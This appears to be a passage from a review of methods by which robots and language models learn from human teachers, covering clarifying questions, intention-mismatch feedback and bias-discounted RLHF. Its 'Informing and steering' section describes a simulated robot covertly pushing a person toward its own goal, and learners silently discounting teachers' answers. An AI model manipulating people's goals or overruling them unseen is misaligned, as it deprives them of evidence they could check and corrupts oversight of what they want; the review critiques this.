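A robot can also tell the teacher what it is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from an ambiguity in demonstrations. If someone carries a mug past a laptop at 10, 30 and 50 centimetres in three demonstrations, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the mug level. Their version of the noisy-rational model gives each feature of the task its own reliability:

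P(demonstration) is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the amount of feature i in the demonstration (such as distance from the laptop), wᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, every value of wᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well.

A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The program then looks for remaining features that vary more than they would if the person had been attending to them. The robot says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It then treats the new demonstrations as reliable about the laptop and the old ones as reliable about everything else.

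Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, which they guided by hand. The researchers told them all four goals of the task beforehand. Each person gave new demonstrations after hearing the robot's explanation, after watching it attempt the task, and without any guidance.

The researchers scored the learned reward function from 0 to 1, based on the quality of the movements it ranked highest. New demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 when people gave them after an explanation, but lowered it by 0.016 after watching the robot and by 0.018 with no guidance. People found the work about equally demanding in all three conditions, and equal numbers preferred the explanation and watching the robot.

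Most of the gain came from the learner using information about what the person had been asked to attend to. Without the special weighting, the explained demonstrations also lowered the score, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation is still useful, because the weighting is justified only if the learner has asked the question. People given the explanation also said they had emphasised the feature the robot named, whereas those who had watched the robot often picked the wrong one. However, the researchers made sure that the explanation always named the right feature, so the trial didn't test whether the robot could find it.

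The method is designed to detect inattention and would probably miss a firmly held false belief. A teacher who wrongly fears the edge tile keeps the robot away from it every time. Because the robot's distance from the tile hardly varies, the program would classify this feature as well taught and ask about something else.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, look for the teacher's mistake more directly, by asking what each lesson was meant to teach. Their 150 participants taught a virtual robot a puzzle like Sudoku, with pieces that differed in colour, shape and size. A lesson consisted of three pieces. Three blue ones taught the robot "blue", and three pieces of different shapes taught it that shapes must differ. With each lesson, people typed their intention in up to ten words. The robot never used these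 words, but a language model compared them with what the robot had learned:

mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

Someone who means to teach "large" but lays out three small pieces gets a mismatch of 1. Under ordinary feedback this would count as a success, because the robot did learn something. However, if a person intends to teach both colours and shapes and the robot learns only colours, the printed formula gives 0, a perfect match, although the paper's own example gives 0.5.

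The 50 people who got feedback based on their intentions taught the robot an average of 10.5 of the 13 concepts. The average was 9.5 for those told only whether the robot had learned something, and 8.9 for those who got no such feedback. The first group's lead over the second only just reached significance on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

Richter and colleagues take the better teaching as a sign of better understanding, but the people given the intention-based feedback rated their own understanding lowest. They averaged 2.06 out of 5 when asked whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. They may have understood more than they realised, or the feedback may only have told them which lessons to try again, which would improve their teaching without correcting any belief.

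### Discounting answers that look biased

A designer can also leave the teacher's beliefs alone and have the learner trust some answers less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for language models trained on comparisons between two answers. Most methods use the same reliability, β, for every comparison. Horter and colleagues have another language model estimate the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and set

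β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

The threshold c determines how probable bias must be for a choice to be discounted, and k determines how sharply the discount sets in. With c = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.018. At the start of training, when the learner scores all answers equally, each choice affects the scores in proportion to its β. One probably sound choice would therefore have about 18 times the effect of three probably biased ones combined.

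D depends on the answer the person chose as well as the question, so a person who avoids the usual mistake on a tricky question keeps their full weight.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, including the flight instructors' mistake about regression. CogBias has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired a sound answer with a biased one. They marked the biased answer as preferred in three cases out of four, without using human labellers.

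On CogBias, models trained with a fixed or random β gave the sound answer about 2% of the time. The model trained with a varying β gave it 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a model without this training. On BRU, the model trained with a varying β scored 49.2%, and those trained with a fixed or random β scored 9 to 10%. Its 8.3-point lead over the model without this training could be due to chance, because the test had only 21 questions.

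The gain on CogBias depended on how many of the labels were biased:

| Biased labels for each sound one | Sound answers, β fixed at 1 | Sound answers, β varying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle row shows how training can amplify a systematic error. Three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer, so the reward model scored it higher. The language model then learned to give the higher-scoring answer almost every time.

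The remedy works for biases that another model can already recognise. The trained model improved by over 80 points on the 21 biases that the judging model identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point on the four where the judging model's accuracy was close to chance.

That is a serious limit for robot teaching. A judge can see the mistake in an answer to the Linda problem, but a teacher's choice of the long path at the cliff doesn't show that the teacher is mistaken. The judge would have to know that the ground is firm and that this teacher thinks otherwise. The method also needs some teachers who don't share the error. If every answer gets the same low β, the learner only changes the scale of the rewards and still infers that people dislike the edge tile.

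Because the labels were simulated, the trial measures the final model's behaviour but can't show how often real people give biased labels.

### Informing and steering

A robot that can correct a person's beliefs can also change them for other purposes. Tian and colleagues' planner moves a person's θ towards whatever target the designer sets. When θ describes an arm's drift, the target is a fact that anyone can measure, but in another set of simulations θ described what the person wanted.

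In one of these, a simulated person steered an arm to put an object in one of three trays. The person didn't notice that only one tray had room, but the robot's sensors had detected it. Nobody instructed the robot to change the person's mind. It was rewarded for finishing the task with little intervention, and pushing hard early on, until the person adopted its goal, saved effort later. Tian and colleagues assumed for these simulations that the robot was better informed than the person.

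The robot could instead have reported that two trays were full. The person could then have checked, and might have had a reason to use a full tray anyway, such as wanting to empty it first. Pulling the arm towards another tray gives them nothing to check. It also undermines reward learning, because a robot meant to learn what someone wants may collect feedback that only reflects its own influence. The exaggerated drift in the arm study is harder to judge, since it used misleading evidence to lead people to a true belief.

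Changing how people express their preferences raises a milder version of the problem. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* aims to make people's answers fit the formula the learner already uses. Explaining to people how a robot will use their answers seems harmless and could prevent misunderstandings. But one of the paper's methods displays the quantities the formula needs, which requires the designer to know the reward function already. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some formulas in some settings.

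Discounting a teacher's answer overrules the teacher without changing their mind. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. Psychologists don't agree on all of those cases, as Gigerenzer's dispute with Kahneman and Tversky shows. The teacher also can't object, because nobody tells them that their answer counted for less.

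A designer could avoid much of this by giving the teacher the evidence and letting the teacher choose. The robot at the cliff might report that it has crossed the edge tile 500 times without a fall, so the risk is very probably below 0.6%. If the teacher then switches to the short path, a false belief probably explains the earlier choices. If the teacher understands and believes the report but still takes the long path, that is good evidence that the teacher dislikes the tile itself.
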